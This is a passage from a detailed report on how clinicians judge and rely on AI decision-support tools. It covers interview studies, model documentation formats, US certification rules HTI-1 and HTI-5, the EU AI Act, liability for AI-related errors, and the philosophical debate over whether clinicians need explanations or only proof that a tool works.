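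The Emory team recruited through email lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth, so it could not calculate a response rate. Clinicians with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. The team based the mock alerts in its interviews on an alert system that several of the researchers were also involved in trialing, and they acknowledge that this could have biased them in favor of such systems.

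### Wanting an explanation when the tool disagrees

Clinicians who value transparency in general may not want an explanation for every patient. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. Each tried a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that treatment will stop controlling the virus. The mock-up showed three invented patients, with LIME charts of the factors behind each risk estimate.

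One participant quoted by Wu and colleagues would open the tool's explanation if it rated a patient as high-risk and the participant's own estimate was moderate or low, but probably not if the two matched. Wu and colleagues present this as a general finding but quote only that participant to support it. Two earlier studies in the review by Liu and colleagues make it more credible. In one, some participants wanted to examine a tool's logic only when a result was unexpected. In the other, a survey in Greece, medical staff and students considered the reasoning behind a diagnosis particularly important when the diagnosis conflicted with their own.

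A clinician who opens the explanation only when she disagrees with the tool saves time but misses the errors they share. Suppose both sort 100 patients into high and low risk, and each misjudges 20, including 10 whom both misjudge. They will disagree on 20 patients, and she will open the explanations for those but not for the 10 shared errors. Shared errors are likely when both rely on the same faulty record, such as a pharmacy history that lacks a prescription the patient paid for in cash.

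Other participants in the HIV study wanted explanations to help them choose what to do. One said they would address transportation first if the lack of it accounted for half of a patient's risk. Another imagined a chart that attributed 15 percentage points of risk to homelessness, and said they would then ask a social worker about housing. Both steps are sensible, but finding the patient a home would not necessarily lower the risk by the 15 points attributed to homelessness.

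### Results and safety over inner workings

Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*. They asked about devices that read a patient's brain signals and automatically adjust electrical stimulation. Nine clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers. Eleven were most concerned about the output, including whether it was safe and benefited patients. Only three mentioned formal explanation methods, such as feature importance, without being asked.

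Some specialists compared AI with conventional deep brain stimulation, which relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease although doctors do not fully understand how. Seven wanted clear safety boundaries on what a device could do, for example while the patient is driving. An explanation would be little help at that moment because the device acts without waiting for a doctor to read the explanation. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to decide how to respond, so she may have more use for an explanation than these specialists did.

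The specialists wanted realistic trials that showed a benefit to patients. They were also more inclined to trust a system that agreed with their own reasoning or "gut feeling". Agreement is a much weaker test, because a tool that always agrees with the doctor cannot correct her mistakes.

Clinicians also commonly trust a tool because of their experience with it. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Tonekaboni and colleagues of clinicians in Canadian intensive care units and emergency departments. Measures such as sensitivity mattered when these clinicians first took up a tool, but whether they kept using it depended on repeated success with their own patients. A few successes are weak evidence that a tool is reliable. In the mammography experiment, the planted errors came right after a few successes.

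One specialist in Schopp and colleagues' study described a model in which a hormone level was useful for prediction. It was actually a stand-in for a drug that only very sick patients received. The data scientist liked the result, but the specialist recognized that it made no clinical sense. So a doctor with no interest in a network's layers may still spot a serious problem in a list of its inputs.

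### Questions about where the data come from

Few studies have asked clinicians about the data that AI tools use. Of the 22 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 14 dealt with explanations of a tool's outputs, four with the model itself and three with the sources of its data. Only one of those three also covered how the data were processed. Some clinicians in that study said they might trust a system less if they did not know who processed its input data or how the data were processed and stored.

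The reviewers conclude that health professionals are least interested in this kind of explanation. A count of studies cannot establish that, because it partly reflects what researchers chose to ask. The search terms listed in the article include "explainability" and "usability" but nothing about provenance or data quality. One frequently cited study also interviewed people at software and social media companies, so some of the evidence did not come from clinicians.

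Clinicians may also need to learn what they can ask. Interviewees for a Health Education England report on confidence in AI thought that most healthcare workers did not know enough to ask meaningful questions about a model's features. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026). The clinicians wanted to know why, where and how developers had collected the training data. Their questions became more specific once they saw a sample document with a section on class imbalance, meaning that some groups are much more common in the data than others. One asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at one stage of spread to the lymph nodes would suit a patient at the next stage.

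Participants in the American interviews raised questions about live data. The HIV mock-up listed "injection drug use 2022" for one patient, and a participant wanted to know when someone had recorded it. Staff do not ask about drug use at every visit, so an old entry can easily be mistaken for a current one. A nurse in Atlanta told Darla and colleagues, "You never know who put the original information in", and said that more openness about this would increase the nurse's trust. An emergency physician complained that many vital signs in the record were garbage.

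Health Education England gives an example of why clinicians need to know a tool's inputs even if the tool is accurate. Software judges a skin lesion to be benign from a photograph, but the patient has strong risk factors for skin cancer. If the family doctor knows that the software took those factors into account, she may reassure the patient. If not, she may refer the patient to a specialist anyway, and the software will not have reduced anyone's work.

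The table applies some of these questions to the purchased readmission score described earlier.

| What clinicians wanted to know | Who raised it | Who could answer for a purchased score |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients the training data came from and whom the developers left out | Dutch clinicians, in Mingels and colleagues | The company that built the score |
| When someone recorded a fact about the patient | HIV clinicians, in Wu and colleagues | The data supplier, if it kept the dates |
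| Who entered the original information | A nurse, in Darla and colleagues | The pharmacy or the provider that filed the claim |
| What the source data look like before the AI processes them | Specialists, in Schopp and colleagues | The supplier, if its contracts allow it to share them |

A hospital that builds a model from its own records could answer most of these questions itself, but for a purchased score it would have to ask at least two other organizations.

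Clinicians may also ask for data that make the problem worse. Participants in the HIV study said that housing, insurance and family support affected whether patients took their medication, and wanted a model to include these factors. A model with only laboratory results would probably miss a lot. But hospitals often have incomplete records of patients' social circumstances, and buying the missing information would add another source of data that clinicians could not easily check.

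### Three formats for describing a model

Mingels and colleagues also interviewed eight people who develop or introduce medical AI, and showed all 16 participants three ways of documenting a model. A Model Card, a format Google introduced, is a one- or two-page summary written mainly for other developers. Model Facts is a short summary for clinicians, based on the boxes that list a drug's benefits and risks. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for scientific articles about prediction models.

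The participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most, but considered none of the three sufficient on its own. Model Facts did not give the size of the training data or the rules for including patients. The TRIPOD-AI example had more of this information, but some clinicians found parts of it too technical and said they might as well read the whole article. Clinicians also had trouble with the area under the curve. One said that a value of 0.88 did not make a model good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity was wrong for the clinical question.

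The comparison is rough. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, and the researchers deliberately varied the layout, using bullet points in one, a table in another and continuous text in the third. A preference for Model Facts may partly be a preference for its layout. All the clinicians worked in specialized hospitals. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, but 18 did not take part, eight of them for lack of time, so the study probably underrepresents clinicians with the least time to read such documents.

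Clear documentation can still prevent some serious mistakes. The researchers cite INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer recurrence in women who have already completed treatment. Another team used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate. A prominent statement of which patients the tool was intended for might have prevented this. The AI specialists suggested that the software should also block predictions for other patients. Clinicians were divided on this, and some wanted to decide for themselves whether a model applied.

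All three formats describe a model in general, and none is designed to show a nurse that this morning's score is missing or is based on another patient's claims data.

### Trust ratings and actual use

People can rate a tool as trustworthy without any evidence that it works. After using the HIV mock-up, participants gave the statement "This system is trustworthy" an average rating of 3.88 out of 5, although no model was running. The researchers had filled in the risk levels by hand as illustrations and told the participants so, which means the participants can only have been rating the design or how much they would trust a finished product. Wu and colleagues also note that some people gave high ratings without explaining them in detail.

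Answers about trust can also seem contradictory. Of the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI at work, 17 were at least moderately confident in its recommendations, yet 12 named lack of trust as a barrier to its use. At least seven people gave both answers. They may have been thinking of their colleagues' lack of trust, or of different tools.

Approval does not necessarily lead to routine use either. In *Despite Physician Enthusiasm, Wearable Data Adoption Stalled by System Barriers* (2026), the American Medical Association reports a survey of 2,222 doctors in six countries about data from patients' watches, fitness trackers and sensors. Of these doctors, 97% had looked at such data in some capacity, but the rate of integration into care was no higher than 6% in any country. Doctors who had integrated the data into care were more confident in its accuracy, but a survey taken at one time cannot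 show whether they used the data because they trusted it or came to trust it through use.

### Relying on a tool that someone else chose

Hospitals and their record-system vendors usually choose the tools clinicians use, and many clinicians have no say. Staff first see a tool when it appears on the screen. A nurse practitioner told Darla and colleagues that new tools sometimes arrive "without much explanation or any explanation at all". A nurse recalled having no chance to ask questions about a new system, and wanted to know why the hospital was introducing it. These recollections were of earlier software, which was not necessarily AI, but hospitals introduce AI tools through the same record systems.

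Clinicians want AI built into the patient's record because a separate program means more logging in and copying. But a score in the record is hard to avoid, so a NarxCare score shown there may influence a doctor who never decided to consult it.

Checking a score takes time that clinicians may not have. If it took ten minutes to find out why a patient received a particular readmission score, a discharge nurse with 18 patients would need three hours to check every score. Radiologists in a German study that Liu and colleagues reviewed complained of delays and extra steps with AI even when they weren't investigating its output in this way. Participants in a Portuguese study feared that extra AI-related tasks would increase doctors' stress and lead them to accept suggestions uncritically.

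Work pressure can also have the opposite effect. Doctors in rural Chinese clinics often ignored an AI system because it recommended tests and medicines that their clinics did not have. Busy people tend to do whatever takes the least effort, which depends on how the hospital sets up the tool. They may ignore an alert that disappears by itself, but accepting the advice may be quicker if they have to give a reason for dismissing it. Ten of the 11 clinicians interviewed at Emory preferred an opt-in alert to an opt-out one, although the two mock-ups also differed in their wording.

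Health Education England's interviewees warned that junior clinicians, and others working outside their specialty, may readily accept AI advice on conditions they seldom treat. Specialists tended to regard the same advice as "equivalent at best" to their own judgment. The warning was an opinion, not a measurement, but it agrees with the mammography experiment, in which wrong advice reduced inexperienced radiologists' accuracy the most.

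There is less evidence that clinicians follow scores because they would have to justify ignoring them. None of these studies watched clinicians at work to see how often that happens. This explanation is plausible because the score stays in the chart, where someone can examine it if the patient later comes to harm. Doctors and nurses in one American study wanted to know how patients and their families would view a tool's display. A doctor who sends home a patient whose relatives have seen a red warning would probably have to explain why.

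Following a score can also be hard to justify. HIV clinicians told Wu and colleagues that they could not defend a decision based on an AI output without knowing how the system had calculated it. The American Medical Association found that legal liability was US doctors' main workflow concern about wearable data. In *Here's how to make the most of patients' wearable data*, it advises doctors to record when and how such data inform their decisions, and to rely on regulator-cleared outputs over proprietary wellness scores.

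## What vendors must disclose and who is liable

Doctors may have to defend a decision they based on a score, and the law affects how much they can find out about the score beforehand. In the United States, a federal rule has required makers of health record software to disclose specified information about predictive tools since January 2025, but the government is removing those requirements on December 28, 2026. A separate law exempts some decision support from medical device regulation if professionals can review the basis of its recommendations.

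### What HTI-1 required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for health record software. Developers don't have to apply, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for a Medicare program that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

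ONC's binding rule HTI-1, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), added requirements for AI to the program. They applied to "predictive decision support interventions", which the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, defines as technology that supports decisions with algorithms or models that derive relationships from training or example data. This definition covers both a logistic regression with two inputs and a large language model. It excludes a drug warning that a pharmacist wrote as a rule, although HTI-1 had a shorter list of disclosures for such tools.

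Certified software had to show users 31 source attributes for each predictive tool that the software's developer supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, validation and performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring.

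Developers could mark some attributes as unavailable, including those on external validation. A hospital might therefore find that the developer had no external validation to report, which would still be useful to know before buying the tool.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, such as unreliable or unfair results, and to publish a summary of how they did so. But they only had to make the source attributes available to the software's users, so a researcher at a hospital without the tool had no right to see them.

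### Tools and data from other companies

Whether HTI-1 covered a third-party tool depended on how the hospital got it.

| Origin of the tool | What the record-system vendor had to provide |
|---|---|
| The vendor built it | The source attributes |
| Another company built it, and the vendor supplies it as part of its own product | The source attributes |
| The hospital bought it separately from another company | Fields in which the hospital could enter the attributes |
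| The hospital built it | The same fields |

A company with no certified product that sold a readmission score directly to hospitals therefore had no duty under HTI-1 to disclose anything about it. This gap was probably large. In a national survey by Chang and colleagues, about half of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from companies other than their record-system vendor, although that vendor may have supplied some of these models as part of its own product.

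The rule covered third-party data only indirectly. Developers had to describe the people in the training data and disclose whether a tool used certain kinds of input, such as race or social circumstances. They did not have to name the company that supplied the live data or trace an individual patient's records. The nurse could have learned from a complete list of attributes how well the readmission formula with a purchased score performed in tests. She would not have learned from it that the supplier had changed its method in April, or that some of the claims belonged to another woman.

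### What HTI-5 removes

ONC proposed on December 29, 2025, to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, published on October 28, 2026, removes 14 and revises seven, including the one for decision support. According to National Law Review, ONC deleted that criterion's source attributes, the requirement to let users see and change them, and the risk-management duties. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that annual reviews also end.

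Vendors do not have to delete the descriptions they have already written, and they may keep them up to date, stop updating them or charge for them. Hospitals should be most wary of descriptions that are no longer updated, because one that is accurate for the 2026 version may be wrong after the product's next update and would look the same on the screen.

According to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) opposing the proposal, ONC justified the change by arguing that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the information, that the expected benefits and savings had not appeared, that other companies selling health AI did not face the same requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. In the final rule, ONC again relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes.

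The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.5 billion (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). That figure covers all the rule's changes, so it does not show what the source attributes cost. ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices.

### Did anyone read the source attributes?

ONC wrote that there was "no publicly available evidence indicating a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed one of the attributes. The absence of public evidence is a poor measure of use, though it would be a serious argument against requiring the attributes if clinicians had ignored them for a year. The requirement was less than a year old when ONC made the proposal, and a hospital that consulted the list had no particular reason to say so publicly. Record-system developers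 could have counted how often users opened the list, but they stood to save money if ONC removed the requirement.

Counting the people who read the attributes would not show whether the disclosure requirement works. One analyst who reads them before the hospital buys a tool, and finds that the developer never tested it on patients like the hospital's own, could protect thousands of patients even if no nurse ever opened the list. A better study would compare the tools that hospitals chose, or the cut-offs they set, with and without the information. ONC pointed out that no published research showed that the requirement had improved hospitals' evaluation or use of AI, and ONC's opponents did not produce any.

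California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that health care providers had told his office they needed understandable information from vendors. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency in AI as important. Members of a group that promotes responsible AI are likely to say that, and the survey doesn't show whether they would use the information. The fact that 36 health systems have tried the coalition's own version of the model card is somewhat stronger evidence of demand.

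Bonta's office gathered more direct evidence of what hospitals know when it began asking California hospitals in 2022 about the commercial algorithms they used. Many relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta's letter does not give the number of hospitals or separate answers from before and after January 2025, so it shows that hospitals needed more information but not that the source attributes provided it.

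The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians objected that without a standard list they would have to vet AI themselves. Legal 500 reports that ONC responded to similar complaints about other parts of the rule by saying customers probably already pay for the functions it is removing and may now see a separate price for them. Large hospitals might benefit from separate pricing, but a small one with no statistician would have to work out which questions to ask before it could compare prices.

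The complaint about unequal treatment had some merit, because a vendor with certified software had to describe its readmission tool while a competitor without certified software did not. But ONC could also have addressed this by seeking rules for the competitor, perhaps with new authority from Congress. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it had not committed to new disclosure requirements when HTI-5 came out.

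### The four-part test for exemption from device rules

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is exempt from device rules if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
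3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It is intended to let her "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

This test is binding law, but the FDA's guidance interpreting it, reissued on January 29, 2026, does not bind companies or courts. The new version is more lenient toward software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the rest of the test.

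AI that reads X-rays fails the first condition no matter how well its output is explained. For software that uses only records, the fourth condition is usually the hardest to meet. Since 2022 the FDA has advised developers to describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also advises them to show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that someone making an urgent decision may not have time to review this information, which would be a problem for many sepsis alerts.

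The table applies the test to the readmission formula.

| Condition | Does the formula meet it? |
|---|---|
| No image or signal | Yes. It uses a reported laboratory value and a number. |
| Medical information | Uncertain. Prescriptions and diagnoses qualify, but a score based partly on address history might not. |
| Support for a professional's decision | Probably, if the nurse uses it to plan a patient's care. |
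| Independent review | Probably not, if she sees only the score. |

The nurse cannot review the basis for the supplier's score of 0.8. The vendor could argue that Congress based the condition on what the software is intended to do, and that a general description of the purchased score is enough. That argument would be fairly convincing if the screen also listed the prescriptions and diagnoses behind the patient's score and warned of missing data. If the supplier will not release those facts, the nurse probably has nothing to review independently.

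A formula that fails the test may still be legal. It may count as a device, in which case the FDA may require a review before sale, depending on the risk, or decide not to enforce its rules. Software for purely administrative work has a separate exemption, so a vendor might sell the score for planning staff levels while nurses use it to decide who gets a home visit.

Developers normally decide for themselves whether a tool is exempt, and the FDA does not have to approve their conclusion. A doctor who learns that a tool is exempt therefore cannot assume that anyone at the agency checked whether she could review the basis for its recommendations. The dispute over NarxCare is partly about the same exemption. Once the source attributes disappear, the condition that clinicians be able to review this basis will probably be the main federal incentive for vendors of exempt tools to explain them to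 clinicians.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, or a safety component of one. This category includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act has no counterpart to the American exemption for tools that a professional can review.

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance and, where appropriate, its training data and the input data it needs. Providers must also document where the training data came from, but this record is mainly for regulators, so clinicians may never see it.

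The provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A hospital must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The experiments with heat maps showed that clinicians who are able to reject advice may still not recognize when they should.

Unlike HTI-1, the Act deals directly with a provider's suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component or service for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A purchased score would probably count as a component or service, but it is less clear whether a plain feed of insurance claims would. Hospitals must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as they control those data, and a hospital that buys a finished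 score may have very little control.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to uses on a separate list, such as emergency patient triage, but not to tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Because the right belongs to the person affected by the decision, a doctor could not use it to make a vendor explain a readmission score.

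These duties are binding law, but their start has been delayed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

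### When the doctor is liable

In the United States, malpractice is mostly a matter of state law. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers reason from cases about drugs, devices and older software. A patient who sues a doctor generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused the harm.

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the consequences for AI in a 2019 article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Their scenarios show that liability depends on whether the doctor gave standard care, not on whether the AI was right. These are the scenarios in which the patient comes to harm:

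| AI's advice | What the doctor does | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Standard care, right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |
| Unusual treatment, right for this patient | Rejects it | No |

The legally safest course for a doctor is to give standard care and use AI to confirm it, even if the AI would sometimes recommend something better. This may change as AI becomes part of standard care. A doctor could then be at fault for ignoring a well-tested alert, just as she might be for ignoring an abnormal blood test.

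A low readmission score would be a poor defense for a doctor who sent home a patient struggling to breathe, because a careful doctor would have examined the patient. The defense would be much stronger if the patient looked well and the only warning was in a pharmacy record that the data supplier had matched to someone else. The doctor would still have to show what was on the screen that day, which could be difficult if the hospital kept no log.

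### Hospitals, vendors and suppliers

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. In many states it can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing, maintaining or supervising equipment. If the readmission software replaced missing scores with 0 for a month and nobody checked, the patient's lawyer could blame the hospital without criticizing the doctor.

Hospitals also have duties under civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids providers from discriminating, and its regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use inputs measuring race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. HTI-5 does not change this. Attorney General Bonta's office argues that the loss of source attributes will make it harder for providers to comply. This argument is strongest for purchased scores, because a hospital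 may not know whether its supplier uses age or sex. Bonta has also warned that, under his interpretation of existing California law, predicting patients' needs from past claims could be illegal if it denies care to people who previously had little access to it.

The patient could sue the vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In some states the patient would have to identify a safer design, which is difficult when the vendor keeps the existing one secret. A vendor can argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who then made an independent decision. Courts developed that argument for prescription drugs, and it is weak if the doctor had no way to check the score.

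The company that supplied the wrong woman's claims data may be the hardest to hold liable, because it has no contract with the patient and she may not know it exists. A lawsuit can force companies to release documents, as the UnitedHealth case did, but only after the patient has been harmed.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, adopted partly to deal with such problems of proof, treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Member states must bring the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

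### What contracts shift

A contract between a hospital and a vendor can determine who ultimately pays. Suppose a patient wins $2 million from the hospital because of an error in the vendor's software, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, which are $200,000. Even if the vendor accepts full blame, the hospital or its insurer must pay the other $1.8 million. An indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses, could shift the cost either way. The contract generally cannot stop the patient from suing the vendor directly, because she did not sign it.

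Contract terms that shield vendors from liability are older than today's AI. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for health record systems, which protected vendors even when their software contributed to an error. Vendors reasoned that clinicians, as trained professionals, should catch the software's mistakes. But a doctor who may be able to notice a wrong dose on a screen cannot be expected to notice that a score of 0.8 should have been 0.4.

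Lawyers writing in Legal 500 advise providers to review their license and service agreements, since much of what certification used to guarantee will depend on contracts after HTI-5. As a condition of purchase, a hospital could ask for the 31 source attributes, notice of updates, permission to test the tool and publish the results, and a list of outside data suppliers. A large health system may have the bargaining power to get these terms, while a rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

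A vendor's promise in a contract is useful only if it is true and enforced. Bonta's letter cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health care AI developer that Texas had accused of making false claims to providers about its products. Existing law can therefore punish some misleading statements by vendors, but it does little about vendors that say nothing.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

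*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an American Medical Association issue brief from the fall of 2026 assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI. The association argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Its earlier policy also held that anyone who requires physicians to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks should bear the liability.

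The brief is a proposal from an organization that represents doctors, and it does not change anyone's legal duties. Its argument about control is still reasonable, because liability can only prevent errors if it falls on someone able to prevent them. For the readmission score, the argument would lead to roughly this division:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The supplier matched the patient to another woman's claims | The supplier |
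| The supplier changed its method without notice | The supplier, or the hospital if it monitored incoming scores |
| The software replaced a missing score with 0 | The company that built the formula, or the hospital if it tested for missing data |
| The doctor ignored obvious breathlessness because the score was low | The doctor |

Several of these may happen to the same patient, and a court would have to decide how much each contributed. Developers could also object that they do not control how hospitals use their tools, much as Epic did when it defended its first sepsis model. A hospital that sets its own cut-off, or uses a score for patients it was not designed for, should take responsibility for that choice, provided the vendor gave it the information needed to choose well.

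## Whether clinicians need explanations or only proof that a tool works

A doctor can meet every legal duty and still not know whether she should act on a tool's score. Philosophers and doctors disagree about this most sharply when a tool performs well in tests but nobody can explain its outputs. Holm (2023) names the two main positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a clinician may use a black box if it has passed safety and reliability tests like those for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she also needs an explanation that lets her understand why the tool produced a particular output.

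Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on this question published over six years. They found no consensus and no trend toward either side. They conclude that explanations are unnecessary as long as a clinician makes the decision.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for proof over explanation in 2019. In outline, he argues:

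1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work in trials, even if nobody knows how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood it, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood.
2. Medical theories are often wrong, so careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, and trials later showed that it did not.
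3. A less accurate tool misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests.
4. Doctors may therefore use a tool of proven accuracy without an explanation. A blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence of some other benefit, is "a lethal prejudice".

A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen replies that lithium is the wrong comparison. A psychiatrist does not know what lithium does in the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient, and she would choose differently if the trials had included hardly anyone of the patient's age. With a black box, she does not know why the tool made its recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare her patient with the people in the training data. That is a good answer if the developer describes those people, but accuracy figures alone do not give her the description she needs.

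London also defends the pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk. He argues that it correctly predicted the chance of death under usual care, which for these patients included intensive treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that treatment. He is right, but an accuracy test can miss that danger. The model would have passed a test on those records because the patients with asthma did survive. To see the danger, someone had to know that asthma lowered the score or that the model had no data on treatment.

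Blackman and Veerapen add the mathematical argument that the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is true, but the two may perform equally well, as Rudin believes they often do on data in named columns. Developers also have to choose among the models they can build from limited data, and a simpler one sometimes does better on new patients.

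### Reliable processes

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that transparency cannot deliver what its supporters want. Suppose network A classifies moles, and program P explains A's answers by a mole's size, shape and color. P shows a doctor an attractive picture, but P may be as opaque as A, so she has no good reason to believe the picture reflects what A did. A third program to explain P would have the same problem.

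They hold that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable process, even if she can't see how that process works. They call this view computational reliabilism. In earlier work on computer simulations, Durán and Nico Formanek named four grounds for calling a process reliable: validation, stable results when conditions vary slightly, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgment.

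The argument against relying on a separate program to explain an opaque model is convincing for post hoc explanations, but an interpretable model does not need such an explainer. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because researchers can test whether explanations are faithful to the model, as they did by scrambling networks' weights. If passing enough good tests can justify trust in an opaque model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explainer.

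Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a reliable tool can stop being reliable. In their example, an algorithm correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep rating patients from that area as severely ill, and some may have unnecessary surgery. The error is hard to notice because a patient whose harmless tumor was removed looks like a success. They think only randomized trials would reveal the overtreatment. Even a well-run trial from before the tool's introduction would not help, because the factory would still have been open.

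Durán and Jongsma distinguish between believing a reliable diagnosis and deciding how to act on it. The diagnosis can justify a doctor's belief that a patient has cancer, but it does not by itself justify chemotherapy, which also depends on what the patient wants. Véliz and colleagues accept this distinction but doubt that it is always clear in practice. A program that recommends chemotherapy may already contain a judgment about how much pain an extra year of life is worth, and if the program is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find that judgment.

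### The argument from false reassurance

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanations give doctors false hope. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced a network's output but not which feature in that area mattered. People tend to fill that gap with their own reasons, so a radiologist who sees color over a shadow may assume that the network responded to the same feature she did. Even a correct account of how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is right. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want developers to put less effort into explanations and more into validating models in many different populations, and to show that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalized groups do not suffer disproportionately.

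This is a demanding form of the Validation View. An area under the curve would not be enough evidence, and few of the tools hospitals now use would pass. Someone who holds this view should be as wary of most deployed black boxes as someone who wants explanations.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgments, yet colleagues rely on them. Science also uses literally false models, such as Holm's example of the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but still helps predict how gases behave. Similarly, an approximate explanation may help a doctor predict how changing an input would change a score. The paper also cites an experiment in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more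 accurate than those with the AI's output alone, a better result than in most of the experiments with clinicians described earlier.

Hatherley and colleagues' comparison with human experts works for some uses of an explanation but not others. Suppose a tool attributes a high score to the patient's low sodium, although the score really came from the patient's pharmacy history. If the doctor had overlooked the sodium, the explanation is still a useful reminder. If the doctor finds that the sodium value was a typing error, she will expect correcting it to lower the score, but it will not. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a similar case, in which a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money but really fears for his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change his mind.

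### The decision about one patient

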